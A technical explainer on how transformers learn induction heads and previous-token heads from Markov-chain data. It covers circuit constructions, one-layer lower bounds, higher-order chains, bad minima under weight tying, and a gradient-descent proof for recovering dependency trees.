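# How transformers learn structure and induction heads during training

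## Induction heads, Markov chains and the meaning of structure

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word or symbol in the input and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has already contained "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction. The rule works for any pair of symbols, including pairs that never occurred in training. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a network uses information in the current input to predict better, without any change to its weights. In-weights learning instead relies on associations that training has stored in the weights.

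Transformers learn induction heads during training through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the prediction error. The heads often appear suddenly, after a long stretch with little visible progress. Theorists have tried to prove that gradient descent must produce them, at least in simplified models, while experimenters have tried to find out which part of the mechanism forms last and delays the whole. Much of this work uses artificial sequences from simple random processes, especially Markov chains, because the researcher then knows exactly what the network has to learn.

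### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in artificial tasks, arbitrary symbols. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of next-token probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it. Training therefore consists of predicting the next token at every position. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when that probability is 1/2, zero when it is 1, and infinite when it is 0.

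The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each position. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score (a logit) for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and in which layers can use different directions for different information. One vector can therefore encode the position's own token in some directions and a fact about a neighbouring token in others.

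Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream. Every position $j$ up to and including $i$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is its residual vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, passed through a softmax, give attention weights that sum to 1, and the head adds the weighted average of the values, multiplied by an output matrix $W_O$, to the stream at position $i$:

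$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Transformers also have feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues omit them from most of their analysis, as do many of the theoretical papers.

In the formula, queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values and outputs determine what it does with the token it attends to. In an induction head, the first pair does the matching and the second does the copying. The two pairs have separate weights, so a model can learn one while the other is still close to random.

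### The two-layer circuit

Suppose the context contains A followed by B, and the current token is A again. An induction head has to attend to B, and the reason is that A stood just before B. But an attention score depends only on the residual vectors at the two positions involved. In the first layer the vector at B's position encodes B and perhaps its place in the sequence, and nothing about the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give this as the reason why the head needs help from an earlier layer. (There is also a formal proof that one layer of modest size cannot do the job.)

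A previous-token head in the first layer provides this help. At each position, it attends to the token immediately before and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the current position's residual stream. B's position then encodes both its own token, B, and the previous token, A.

The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query from the current token and its keys from the output of the previous-token head. The query matches the key at any position whose preceding token is the same as the current token, so the head attends to the token after each earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since one head's output feeds another head's keys. The value and output weights then read the attended token's identity and raise its logit. Without the previous-token head, the keys contain nothing for the query to match, even if the second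 layer's matching weights are perfect. During training, the previous-token head also depends on the second layer. On its own it does little for this prediction, so gradient descent is unlikely to produce one until something in the second layer can use it.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, give explicit weights for such a circuit, with one head per layer. They divide the residual stream into three blocks. Block one holds the current token. The first layer writes the preceding token into block two. The second layer takes its query from block one and its keys from block two. It writes the tokens it attends to into block three, which the model uses to make its prediction.

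Take the sequence A B A C A B A, with the last A as the current token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Preceding token (from the previous-token head) | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Attention from position 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The preceding token is A at positions 2, 4 and 6. These hold B, C and B, so the averaged output is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. The zeros in the last row are an idealisation, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If a match earns a score of 2 and a mismatch a score of 0, B receives about 0.56, C 0.28 and A 0.15. With a match score of 5 the figures are 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. With a match score of 0 all seven positions count equally and the output is 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C, which is simply how often each token has occurred. Predicting from those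 frequencies is the unigram solution, and predicting from which token followed which is the bigram solution. The unigram solution makes A the favourite here, although A has never followed A. (In the explicit construction the averages serve directly as probabilities. A model that ends in a softmax has to approximate them.)

Descriptions of induction heads often use a simpler rule, which is to find one match and copy the token after it. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) construct two versions in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer weights. One copies the token after the most recent match, and the other copies the token that has followed most often. On their test string, A C A B D A C D C A, the outputs differ only at the ninth position. The token there is C, which was followed by A the first time and by D the second. The most-recent rule returns D, while the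 most-frequent rule breaks the tie alphabetically and returns A.

On A B A C A B A, both rules return B and give C no probability. That is right for text that repeats word for word, but wrong when the next token is random. If B follows A two times in three, averaging over all matches gives an expected loss of 0.64 nats per prediction, while a model that puts all its probability on B has infinite loss the first time C appears. Edelman and colleagues call an induction head that averages over all matches a statistical induction head.

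Even the plain average is slightly off for short contexts. If every set of next-token probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each count, giving $(c+1)/(N+S)$, where $c$ is how often a given token followed the current one, $N$ is the number of earlier occurrences of the current token, and $S$ is the number of different tokens. For the example, this gives B 1/2, C 1/3 and A 1/6. The correction shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. After 300 earlier A's, 200 of them followed by B, the plain average gives B 0.667 and the corrected estimate gives 0.663.

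Elhage and colleagues found a version of this idealised circuit in a two-layer attention-only model trained on text. A single first-layer head fed the keys of the induction heads. It attended mainly to the previous token, and somewhat to the present token and the one two back. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words go together is useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When there was no match, an induction head attended to the first token of the input and did nothing.

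Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reported a more quantitative test on similar two-layer models. He and his colleagues replaced a head's attention with the textbook pattern and measured how much this reversed the increase in loss caused by deleting the head. The substitution recovered 99% of the loss for the previous-token head. It recovered about 65% for the induction head, and another 10% when the pattern also allowed matches on two consecutive tokens. This suggests that the theory describes the previous-token head almost exactly but leaves out a fair amount of what the induction head does.

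In GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another way to build an induction head. An earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions, and the induction head shifts those positions forward by one to decide where to attend. This requires position information in the residual stream, which the models in their own study did not have.

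### Markov chains and the two things to learn

A Markov chain of order $k$ is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the $k$ tokens before it. A transition matrix describes an order-1 chain, with a row for each current token, a column for each next token, and probabilities that sum to 1 along every row. With three possible tokens, this matrix has three rows. An order-2 chain on the same tokens needs nine rows, one for each pair, and the number triples with each further increase in order. Some papers describe these chains as $n$-gram processes, where $n = k + 1$, so a bigram process is a chain of order 1.

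If every training sequence came from the same transition matrix, a transformer would not need induction, because it could store the transition probabilities in its weights. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with only an input and an output matrix, and no attention layers, can approximate such probabilities, and that larger models also store some of them, such as the high probability of "Obama" after "Barack" regardless of the rest of the text.

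Edelman and colleagues rule this out by drawing a new transition matrix for each sequence, with every row chosen uniformly at random, so a table memorised from one sequence is useless for the next. In every sequence, though, the next token depends only on the current token. The theoretical papers call this pattern of dependence "structure". Because it is common to all sequences, training has to put it into the weights, as a first layer that attends one step back and a second layer that compares tokens. The transition probabilities differ between sequences, so the finished circuit has to estimate them from the context each time.

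Edelman and colleagues found that trained two-layer transformers came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the best possible predictions given the context and the distribution from which the matrices are drawn. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats that finding but points out that the experiment assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a model trained repeatedly on the same few matrices could do well by recognising them, without learning a general procedure for estimating a new one.

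Theorists draw the pattern of dependence as a causal graph, with an arrow into each position from every earlier position that helps determine its token. In a chain of order 1, one arrow enters each position after the first, from the position just before it, and in a chain of order 2, two arrows enter each position after the second, from the two positions before it. Arrows can also skip positions. If the token at position 5 depends only on position 2, the first layer has to attend from 5 to 2, and a previous-token head would retrieve the token at position 4 instead.

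"Causal" refers here only to the order in which the process generates the data. The model sees finished sequences. Nobody changes a token by hand and regenerates the rest to see what happens, so a theorem about recovering the graph makes no claim about learning causes from interventions. The hard part of ordinary causal inference, telling cause from effect, does not even come up, because every arrow runs from an earlier position to a later one. What remains is to find out which earlier positions matter. (The "causal mask" in a transformer is something else again, namely the rule $j \le i$ in the attention formula, which stops the model from looking ahead.)

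### Plateaus, phase changes and the measures of induction

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. A phase change is a rapid fall in the loss, or a rapid rise in some ability, after a plateau or a period of slow progress. Olsson and colleagues reported such a change in language models in 2022 and compared it to ice melting. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, and whether a change looks sudden can depend on the quantity plotted. The loss averages over every token, so an ability that matters for few of them can appear suddenly without visibly changing the loss curve. Edelman and colleagues also cite a warning from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that some apparent jumps are gradual under a better-chosen measure.

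For this reason, researchers also score the heads themselves. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that shows both matching and copying on repeated random tokens, and they measure the two separately.

The prefix-matching score measures how much attention each token gives to the tokens that came right after its earlier copies, in a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A head that always attends to those tokens scores close to 1. The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repetition. It measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token it attends to, as a share of all the logit increases it causes. The result is rescaled to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens' logits, to 1. The previous-token score is the average attention from each position to the one before it on ordinary text, and it identifies the induction head's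 first-layer partner.

The two main scores, prefix matching and copying, can differ widely for the same head. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one head that helped to translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further before it becomes a prediction, which a measure of direct effects would miss. A low copying score is therefore weaker evidence that a head doesn't copy in a deep model than in a two-layer model.

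Small controlled experiments often use a simpler measure. When the context contains one right token to attend to and one wrong one, the experimenter subtracts the attention on the wrong token from the attention on the right one. The difference is 1 for a perfect induction head and −1 for a head that puts all its attention on the wrong token. A difference of 0 can mean either that the head splits its attention evenly between the two or that it attends to neither. Because the measure covers only attention, it can reach 1 while the copying weights are still untrained and the model's predictions have not improved.

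## What one layer and two layers can do on Markov data

A transformer can fail at a task either because no setting of its weights solves it or because gradient descent doesn't find one that does. A proof that no weights solve the task therefore also shows that training can't succeed. An explicit construction, like the two-layer circuit of Edelman and colleagues, shows that a solution exists but not that training will find it.

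A one-layer transformer of modest size cannot represent the solution for Markov data when each sequence comes from its own transition matrix. It can represent the solution when all sequences come from one fixed chain, even without using attention, but training often leaves it with worse predictions than that solution would give.

### The lower bound for one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, study the version of induction that copies the token after the most recent match, or outputs a special symbol if there is no match. They measure a transformer's size by the product $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the dimension of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits of precision. They prove that a one-layer transformer that solves the task on every input of length $n$, even with only three different symbols, must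 have $hmp = \Omega(n)$, which means at least some constant times $n$. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and a precision that grows like $\log n$, provided there are no more than $n$ different symbols. One layer therefore has to be exponentially larger than two, since doubling the length of the input doubles the size that one layer needs but adds only a constant to the size that two layers need.

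The proof uses the transformer to send messages in a game called INDEX. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name bit $i^*$ of her string. Because Alice does not know $i^*$, her message needs at least $k$ bits. With fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give a wrong answer for one of them when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

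Alice and Bob now write a sequence together, using the symbols 0, 1 and "?". Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions, with a "?" just before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. A final "?" ends the sequence, so $n = 2k+1$. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, they get

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The last "?" has occurred once before, and the token after that occurrence is 1, Alice's third bit. Any transformer that solves the induction task gives Bob his answer at the last position. (Since "?" has only one earlier occurrence, averaging over all matches would give the same answer, so the argument covers the Markov version of the task too.)

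What remains is to see how much Alice must tell Bob so that he can compute the transformer's last output himself. For one head, that output is a weighted average, which splits into her positions and his:

$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}.$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores over Alice's positions, and $A$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by the value vector at that position. $B$ and $Z_B$ are the corresponding sums for Bob's positions and the final "?". Both players know the final token, so both know the query. Alice also knows the key and value at each of her positions, because in the first layer these depend only on the bit there and its place in the sequence. She can therefore compute $A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing $i^*$. She sends Bob the $m$ numbers in $A/Z_A$ and also $\log Z_A$, each rounded to $3p$ bits after the point, and Bob combines them with his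 own sums. Sanford and colleagues check that the rounding leaves an error of at most $2^{-p}$. The message takes $Cmp$ bits for one head and $Chmp$ bits for all $h$ heads, where $C$ is a constant. INDEX requires at least $k$ bits, so $Chmp \ge k = (n-1)/2$.

The argument fails for two layers. After one layer of attention, the vector at the position of Alice's third bit may also contain the token before it, which a previous-token head would copy there. Bob chose that token, so Alice can no longer compute the key on her own. Designing a different short message would not fix the method. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) points out that a small two-layer transformer can check whether two halves of a sequence are identical, which two people who each hold one half cannot do with a short message.

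Two later results confirm that the difficulty lies in connecting neighbouring positions. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) shows that a single small layer can look up a key and return its value if both sit in the same position, but in the induction task they sit in adjacent positions. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer succeeded on random Markov chains once its queries, keys and values were computed using a convolution, an operation that mixes each position with its neighbours. Mamba, a different type of sequence model with a built-in convolution, solved the task with one layer but needed two without the convolution.

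The theorem holds for any encoding of positions and any function applied to each position's output, so adding a feed-forward layer after the attention does not help. But it only covers models that answer correctly on every input, and a one-layer model might still do well on typical ones. The theorem also describes how model size must grow with input length, which may not rule out a one-layer model at practical sizes. For example, a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, and even with $C = 1$ the inequality would not exclude it for inputs shorter than about 295,000 tokens. Experiments are therefore more informative at those sizes. Sanford and colleagues cite Bietti and colleagues, who in 2023 found it hard to train one-layer transformers on an induction task but possible to train two-layer ones.

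A third limitation is that the proof counts bits, so it does not apply to a model with unlimited precision. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) avoids this limitation for a related task, in which the input lists the values of two functions $g$ and $h$ and the model has to compute $h(g(x))$. The paper proves, by a method that does not depend on precision, that a one-layer transformer cannot do this if its size grows more slowly than every fixed power of $n$.

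### Chains with a longer memory

To estimate the probabilities of a chain of order $k$ from the context, a model has to find the earlier places where the last $k$ tokens occurred in the same order and average over what came next. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) defines a $k$th-order induction head as one whose attention is highest at exactly those places.

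The obvious way to match on the previous $k$ tokens is to use $k$ heads in the first layer. Head $j$ attends $j$ positions back, so each position stores the $k$ tokens before it separately, and the second layer compares all $k$ at once. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives explicit weights for this design. The second layer's attention to an earlier position grows as $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the number of the $k$ tokens that match and $\beta$ sets how sharp the attention is. With $k = 2$ and $\beta = 3$, a position where both tokens match gets about 20 times the attention of a position where only one does. A smaller $\beta$ would give partial matches relatively more attention, which could be useful when the context is short and full matches are rare.

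Extra layers can take the place of extra heads. With one head per layer, the first layer adds the previous token to each position's vector, so that each vector covers two tokens. The second layer adds the vector from two positions back, so that each covers four. The window doubles with every layer. Rajaraman and colleagues give the total depth as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$. This must count only the layers that gather tokens, because the formula gives one layer for $k = 1$, where their own circuit has two. With the layer that does the matching, the depth is $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$.

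Both designs use only attention, and both grow with $k$. Rajaraman and colleagues also found a three-layer design with one head per layer that works for every $k$. Its first layer packs the recent tokens into one vector by adding up their encodings, with weights that double at each step back. Different histories therefore give different sums, much as different binary strings give different numbers.

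Suppose $k = 2$ and the only tokens are A and B. Give the more recent token weight 1 and the older one weight 2, and write each sum as a pair (amount of A, amount of B):

| History (older, newer) | Packed vector | Dot product with AB | Dot product after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.89 |
| A B | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.00 |
| B A | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.80 |
| B B | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.45 |

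If the current history is AB, ordinary dot-product attention gives AA a higher score than an exact match because the vector for AA is longer. Once all the vectors have length 1, the exact match scores highest. A transformer can do this rescaling with layer normalisation, a standard component that shifts and scales each position's vector to have mean zero and a fixed variance. If each vector is stored next to its own negative, the mean is already zero, so layer normalisation amounts to dividing by the length.

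Rajaraman and colleagues use a third layer because the model needs two packed vectors at each position, and they compute each in a separate layer. One vector covers the latest $k$ tokens, including the current one, and supplies the query. The other covers the $k$ tokens before the current one and supplies the key. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) first shows that two heads in the same layer can compute both vectors, and then that one head is enough.

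In the one-head version, attention computes only the vector for the preceding tokens, and the feed-forward layer works out the other. The weights are now powers of 3. Write $\mathbf{e}_x$ for the encoding of token $x$, and leave out a common scaling factor. Attention supplies

$$V_n = 3\,\mathbf{e}_{x_{n-1}} + 9\,\mathbf{e}_{x_{n-2}} + \dots + 3^k\,\mathbf{e}_{x_{n-k}},$$

and the feed-forward layer turns it into

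$$U_n = \mathbf{e}_{x_n} + V_n - 3^k\,\mathbf{e}_{x_{n-k}},$$

which adds the current token and drops the oldest. To drop the oldest token, the layer first has to identify it. This is possible because the oldest token always has more than two thirds of the total weight and all the others together have less than one third. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can therefore filter out everything below a threshold, and layer normalisation brings what is left to a standard size. After the tokens B A C with $k = 2$, attention has stored 9 parts B and 3 parts A. The feed-forward layer recognises B, removes its 9 parts and adds one part C. The result, 3 parts A and 1 part C, is the packed history "A C", which the second layer can look for in the earlier context.

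| Components | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2 | $k$ | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Attention only | $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ | 1 | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| With feed-forward layers and normalisation | 3 | 1 | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| With feed-forward layers and normalisation | 2 | 2 | Ekbote and colleagues |
| With feed-forward layers and normalisation | 2 | 1 | Ekbote and colleagues |

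With three possible tokens and sequences of length 128, the last design has 6,720 parameters and the three-layer one has 9,366, whatever the order of the chain. But a longer memory requires more precision, because the number of bits needed per parameter includes one term that grows in proportion to $k$ and another that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. For $k = 8$, the most recent token in $V_n$ has only 0.03% of the total weight, which must remain distinguishable from rounding error.

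Rajaraman and colleagues also ask whether attention-only models could do better than the first two rows of the table, and answer with a conditional lower bound. It assumes that attention in every layer except the last depends only on positions, not on tokens. Under this assumption, a model with one head per layer cannot form a $k$th-order induction head if its depth is at most $1 + \log_2(k-2)$, and a two-layer model cannot form one with $k-3$ or fewer heads in its first layer. These limits are close to what the constructions achieve, but they don't rule out attention-only models that estimate the probabilities in some other way or whose early attention depends on the tokens.

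Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers, with feed-forward layers and normalisation, on randomly drawn chains. With one head per layer, two-layer models learned chains up to order 4, and three-layer models learned order 8, the highest they tried. Edelman and colleagues had reported that single-head models did no better than bigram predictions, but Rajaraman and colleagues stress that their own models needed long training. Under the assumption that early attention doesn't depend on the input, an attention-only model would fail from order 4 with two layers and from order 6 with three. They conclude that the non-linear components make the difference. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate those components, because early attention in their trained models varied somewhat with the input at higher orders.

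There is some direct evidence that trained models use a similar design. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, one-head transformer on chains of order 3. As in their construction, its first layer attended only to the three preceding tokens, with more attention to the older ones. Their proof about gradient descent covers only chains of order 1.

The order can also vary within one chain, with some contexts requiring a longer look back than others. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Zhou and colleagues built a transformer that implements the classical method for such chains exactly, and found that models with two or more layers could learn the task.

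### When a single fixed chain defeats one layer

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, study an easier problem, in which every training sequence comes from the same two-state chain, so the model needs no induction. The chain has states 0 and 1. It moves from 0 to 1 with probability $p$ and from 1 to 0 with probability $q$, so if the current state is $x$, the probability that the next one is 1 is

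$$p + (1 - p - q)\,x .$$

They call $p+q$ the switching factor. When it is below 1, a 1 is more likely after a 1 than after a 0, and the chain tends to stay where it is. When it is above 1, the reverse holds, and the chain tends to alternate. When it is exactly 1, the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

Over a long sequence, state 1 occurs with frequency $p/(p+q)$. The states' long-run frequencies are the chain's stationary distribution, and predicting from them alone is the unigram solution. Makkuva and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can always represent the correct transition probabilities. They also prove that if $p+q > 1$ and the model uses weight tying, the loss has a bad local minimum where the model predicts the stationary distribution whatever the input. No small change to the weights lowers the loss at that point, so gradient descent stops there.

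When $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, the probability of a 1 is 0.6 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. The model at the bad minimum always predicts a 1 with probability $0.6/1.4 = 0.43$. Its loss is 0.683 nats, only slightly below the 0.693 for a fair coin and well above the 0.599 for the correct probabilities.

Weight tying is a common way to save parameters, in which the same vectors encode tokens at the input and score them at the output. To see how it causes the trouble, switch off the attention and the feed-forward layer. Let a 1 in the input add the vector $e$ to the residual stream. Under weight tying, the logit for a 1 in the output is the dot product of the stream with the same $e$, plus a constant. A current 1 therefore raises the logit for another 1 by $e \cdot e = \|e\|^2$, which cannot be negative. But the correct change is

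$$\log\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq},$$

which is −1.79 in the example. The feed-forward layer can reverse the sign, and the solution that Makkuva and colleagues construct for $p+q > 1$ relies on it. Near $e = 0$, with the feed-forward layer still close to zero, making $e$ larger only pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

Their experiments are consistent with this. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, one-layer models with tied weights learned the correct probabilities, and attention contributed only about 1% of the size of the vector it fed into. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, they predicted a 1 after a 0 with probability 0.38 instead of the correct 0.5.

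### How initialisation decides the outcome

The first paper found bad minima only for switching factors above 1. In a follow-up, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, show that they exist below 1 as well, and that the starting weights determine whether training runs into them. They noticed that the weight matrices of trained models were nearly of rank one, meaning that a single direction accounted for almost everything each matrix did. This allowed them to study a reduced model with only two numbers to train. One is $e$, now the size of the embedding, and the other is $w$, the strength and sign of the feed-forward layer. They set attention to zero and keep the constant term at its best value throughout. In the reduced model, a current 1 changes the logit for another 1 by

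$$e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|).$$

The expression in brackets is negative only if $w$ is below $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$. For $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, the correct solutions must lie in that region, and one of them has $w = -1$ and $e \approx 1.34$. The bad minima have $e = 0$, with $w > -0.71$ when $p+q > 1$ and $w < -0.71$ when $p+q < 1$. Standard initialisation draws weights at random from a narrow range around zero, where the expression has the right sign for a chain that tends to stay in the same state and the wrong sign for one that tends to alternate.

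Makkuva and colleagues then work out where each starting point leads. They use gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and find that the quantity

$$e^2 - w^2 - \operatorname{sign}(w)\log|w|$$

stays constant throughout training. Each run therefore moves along a fixed curve, and no run can cross $w = 0$. When $p+q > 1$, all starts with $w \ge 0$ end at a bad minimum. A start with $w$ between −0.71 and 0 reaches a correct solution only if

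$$|e| > \sqrt{w^2 - \log(-w) - 0.85}.$$

The threshold for $|e|$ is about 0.31 at $w = -0.5$ but about 1.75 at $w = -0.02$, so small random weights almost always lead to the bad minimum. When $p+q < 1$, small random weights almost always lead to a correct solution. Starting with $w$ negative and $|e|$ above the threshold leads to a correct solution for every switching factor.

They tested the initialisation on a full one-layer transformer with tied weights, for $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$. They set every coordinate of the embedding to 0.5 and gave the two feed-forward matrices constant entries of 1 and −1. The loss fell to the optimum, while standard initialisation left the model with the unigram solution. When they added attention to the reduced model as a third parameter, they could still prove that training settles at a point where the gradient is zero, but not which starting values lead to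 which of these points. Their plots near zero look much the same as those without attention.

### Untying the weights and adding layers

Removing weight tying also helps, because separate input and output vectors can point in opposite directions. A current 1 can then lower the logit for another 1 without the feed-forward layer. Makkuva and colleagues prove that this change turns the bad minimum into a saddle point, from which the loss decreases in some directions. In their experiments, one-layer models without weight tying learned the correct probabilities for switching factors above and below 1.

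Models with two or more layers also reached the optimum, even with tied weights. The loss first levelled off at the value for the stationary distribution and then dropped. The paper gives experiments but no proof for this case.

Depth did not help with a fixed chain of order 2, made by interleaving two independent copies of the two-state chain so that each token depended on the one two places back. With the full context available, the models predicted the stationary distribution at every depth tested, even for $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$. Restricting attention to a short window of recent tokens solved the problem. A one-layer model learned the right probabilities with a window of 40 tokens but predicted the stationary distribution with a window of 100. Deeper models needed even shorter windows. Rajaraman and colleagues, however, later succeeded on chains up to order 8. They used a new transition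 matrix for every sequence and trained for a long time, so either the data or the length of training could explain the difference.

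## A proof that gradient descent recovers a tree of dependencies

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent can find the weights of a two-layer circuit for random sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token. The first layer learns to attend from each position to the one it depends on. For a first-order Markov chain, the first layer becomes a previous-token head and the second an induction head. The proof works because the gradient on first-layer attention is largest where the statistical dependence between two positions is most direct. It applies to a heavily simplified transformer trained one layer at a time.

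### The task

A causal graph gives each position $i$ at most one parent $p(i)$, which must come earlier in the sequence. The graph therefore consists of one or more trees, whose roots are the positions without a parent. It is the same for all sequences, and the transformer has to learn it.

Each sequence has its own transition matrix $\pi$, drawn from a fixed prior distribution. Root tokens are drawn from the stationary distribution $\mu$ of $\pi$, and every other token is drawn from the row of $\pi$ for its parent's token. The last token, at position $T$, is instead drawn uniformly from the $S$ possible tokens. The model has to predict one further token, drawn from the row for that last token, and the loss counts only this prediction.

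Suppose position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Take the sequence A B A C B A:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | B | A |
| Parent's token | none | A | A | B | A | none |

The last token is A. The tokens whose parent is A are B, A and B, so the best simple estimate is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A. A previous-token head would instead use the tokens directly after an A, which are B and C, and give each a probability of 1/2.

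If the parent of each position is the one just before it, the task is the Markov chain task of Edelman and colleagues. In another special case, every odd position is a root and the parent of the even position that follows, so the sequence consists of pairs, such as inputs $x$ and outputs $f(x)$ of a function that changes from one sequence to the next.

### The disentangled transformer and the reduced model

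Nichani and colleagues use a disentangled transformer, which appends each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. This keeps each piece of information in separate entries. The stream starts with $S$ entries that mark the token and $T$ entries that mark the position, and each one-head layer doubles its length. A single attention matrix replaces the product of the query and key weights, and the output matrix absorbs the value weights.

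They prove that disentangled transformers and ordinary attention-only transformers with the same depth and number of heads can compute the same functions, provided the ordinary ones have enough dimensions. But the two may train differently, because gradient descent on separate query and key matrices takes different steps from gradient descent on their product.

When Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on the task, only three blocks of weights grew large. A block in the first layer compared positions with one another. A block in the second layer compared the last token with the tokens that the first layer had retrieved. The third block, in the output matrix, copied the tokens that the second layer attended to.

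Their reduced model trains the two attention blocks, sets the copying block to the identity matrix, and sets all other weights to zero. For 10 possible tokens and sequences of length 20, this reduces 5,700 trainable weights to 310. The model computes

$$a = \operatorname{softmax}(A^{(1)}), \qquad f = X^\top \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(a\, X A^{(2)\top} x_T\right).$$

Row $i$ of $X$ has a 1 in the column for token $s_i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $x_T$ is the last row. The matrix $A^{(1)}$ has an entry for each pair of positions, and its softmax gives the first-layer attention $a_{ij}$ from position $i$ to position $j \le i$. Row $i$ of $aX$ is therefore the average of the rows of $X$, weighted by the attention from position $i$. The second layer uses $A^{(2)}$ to score each of these averages against $x_T$, and the outer softmax turns the scores into second-layer attention. Multiplying by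 $X^\top$ adds up the attention on all positions that have the same token, and these sums are the predicted probabilities.

A token that does not occur in the sequence gets a probability of zero, which could make the loss infinite. The loss therefore adds a small constant to every prediction.

Training starts with $A^{(1)} = 0$, so each position in the first layer attends equally to itself and to all earlier ones. The second matrix starts at $A^{(2)} = \beta_0 I$, where $\beta_0$ is small and positive and $I$ is the identity matrix, so the second layer starts with a slight tendency to attend to matching tokens. Stage 1 trains only $A^{(1)}$, and stage 2 trains only $A^{(2)}$.

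### Why the gradient favours the parent

With a tiny $\beta_0$, the second layer attends almost equally to all positions, and the model predicts something very close to the unigram solution. Now let position $i$ attend a little more to position $j$. Whenever the token at $j$ equals the last token, position $i$ becomes a slightly better match, so the second layer copies the token at $i$ slightly more. This helps if the token at $i$ is more likely than usual to follow the last token. Averaged over all sequences, the benefit is proportional to

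$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\; P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\right] - 1 .$$

The fraction compares how often $s'$ follows $s$ with how often $s'$ occurs at all. If the tokens at $i$ and $j$ are independent, $g_{ij}$ is zero. The gradient that Nichani and colleagues derive is, up to small errors, the gradient of

$$L \approx L_{\text{unigram}} - \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, g_{ij} .$$

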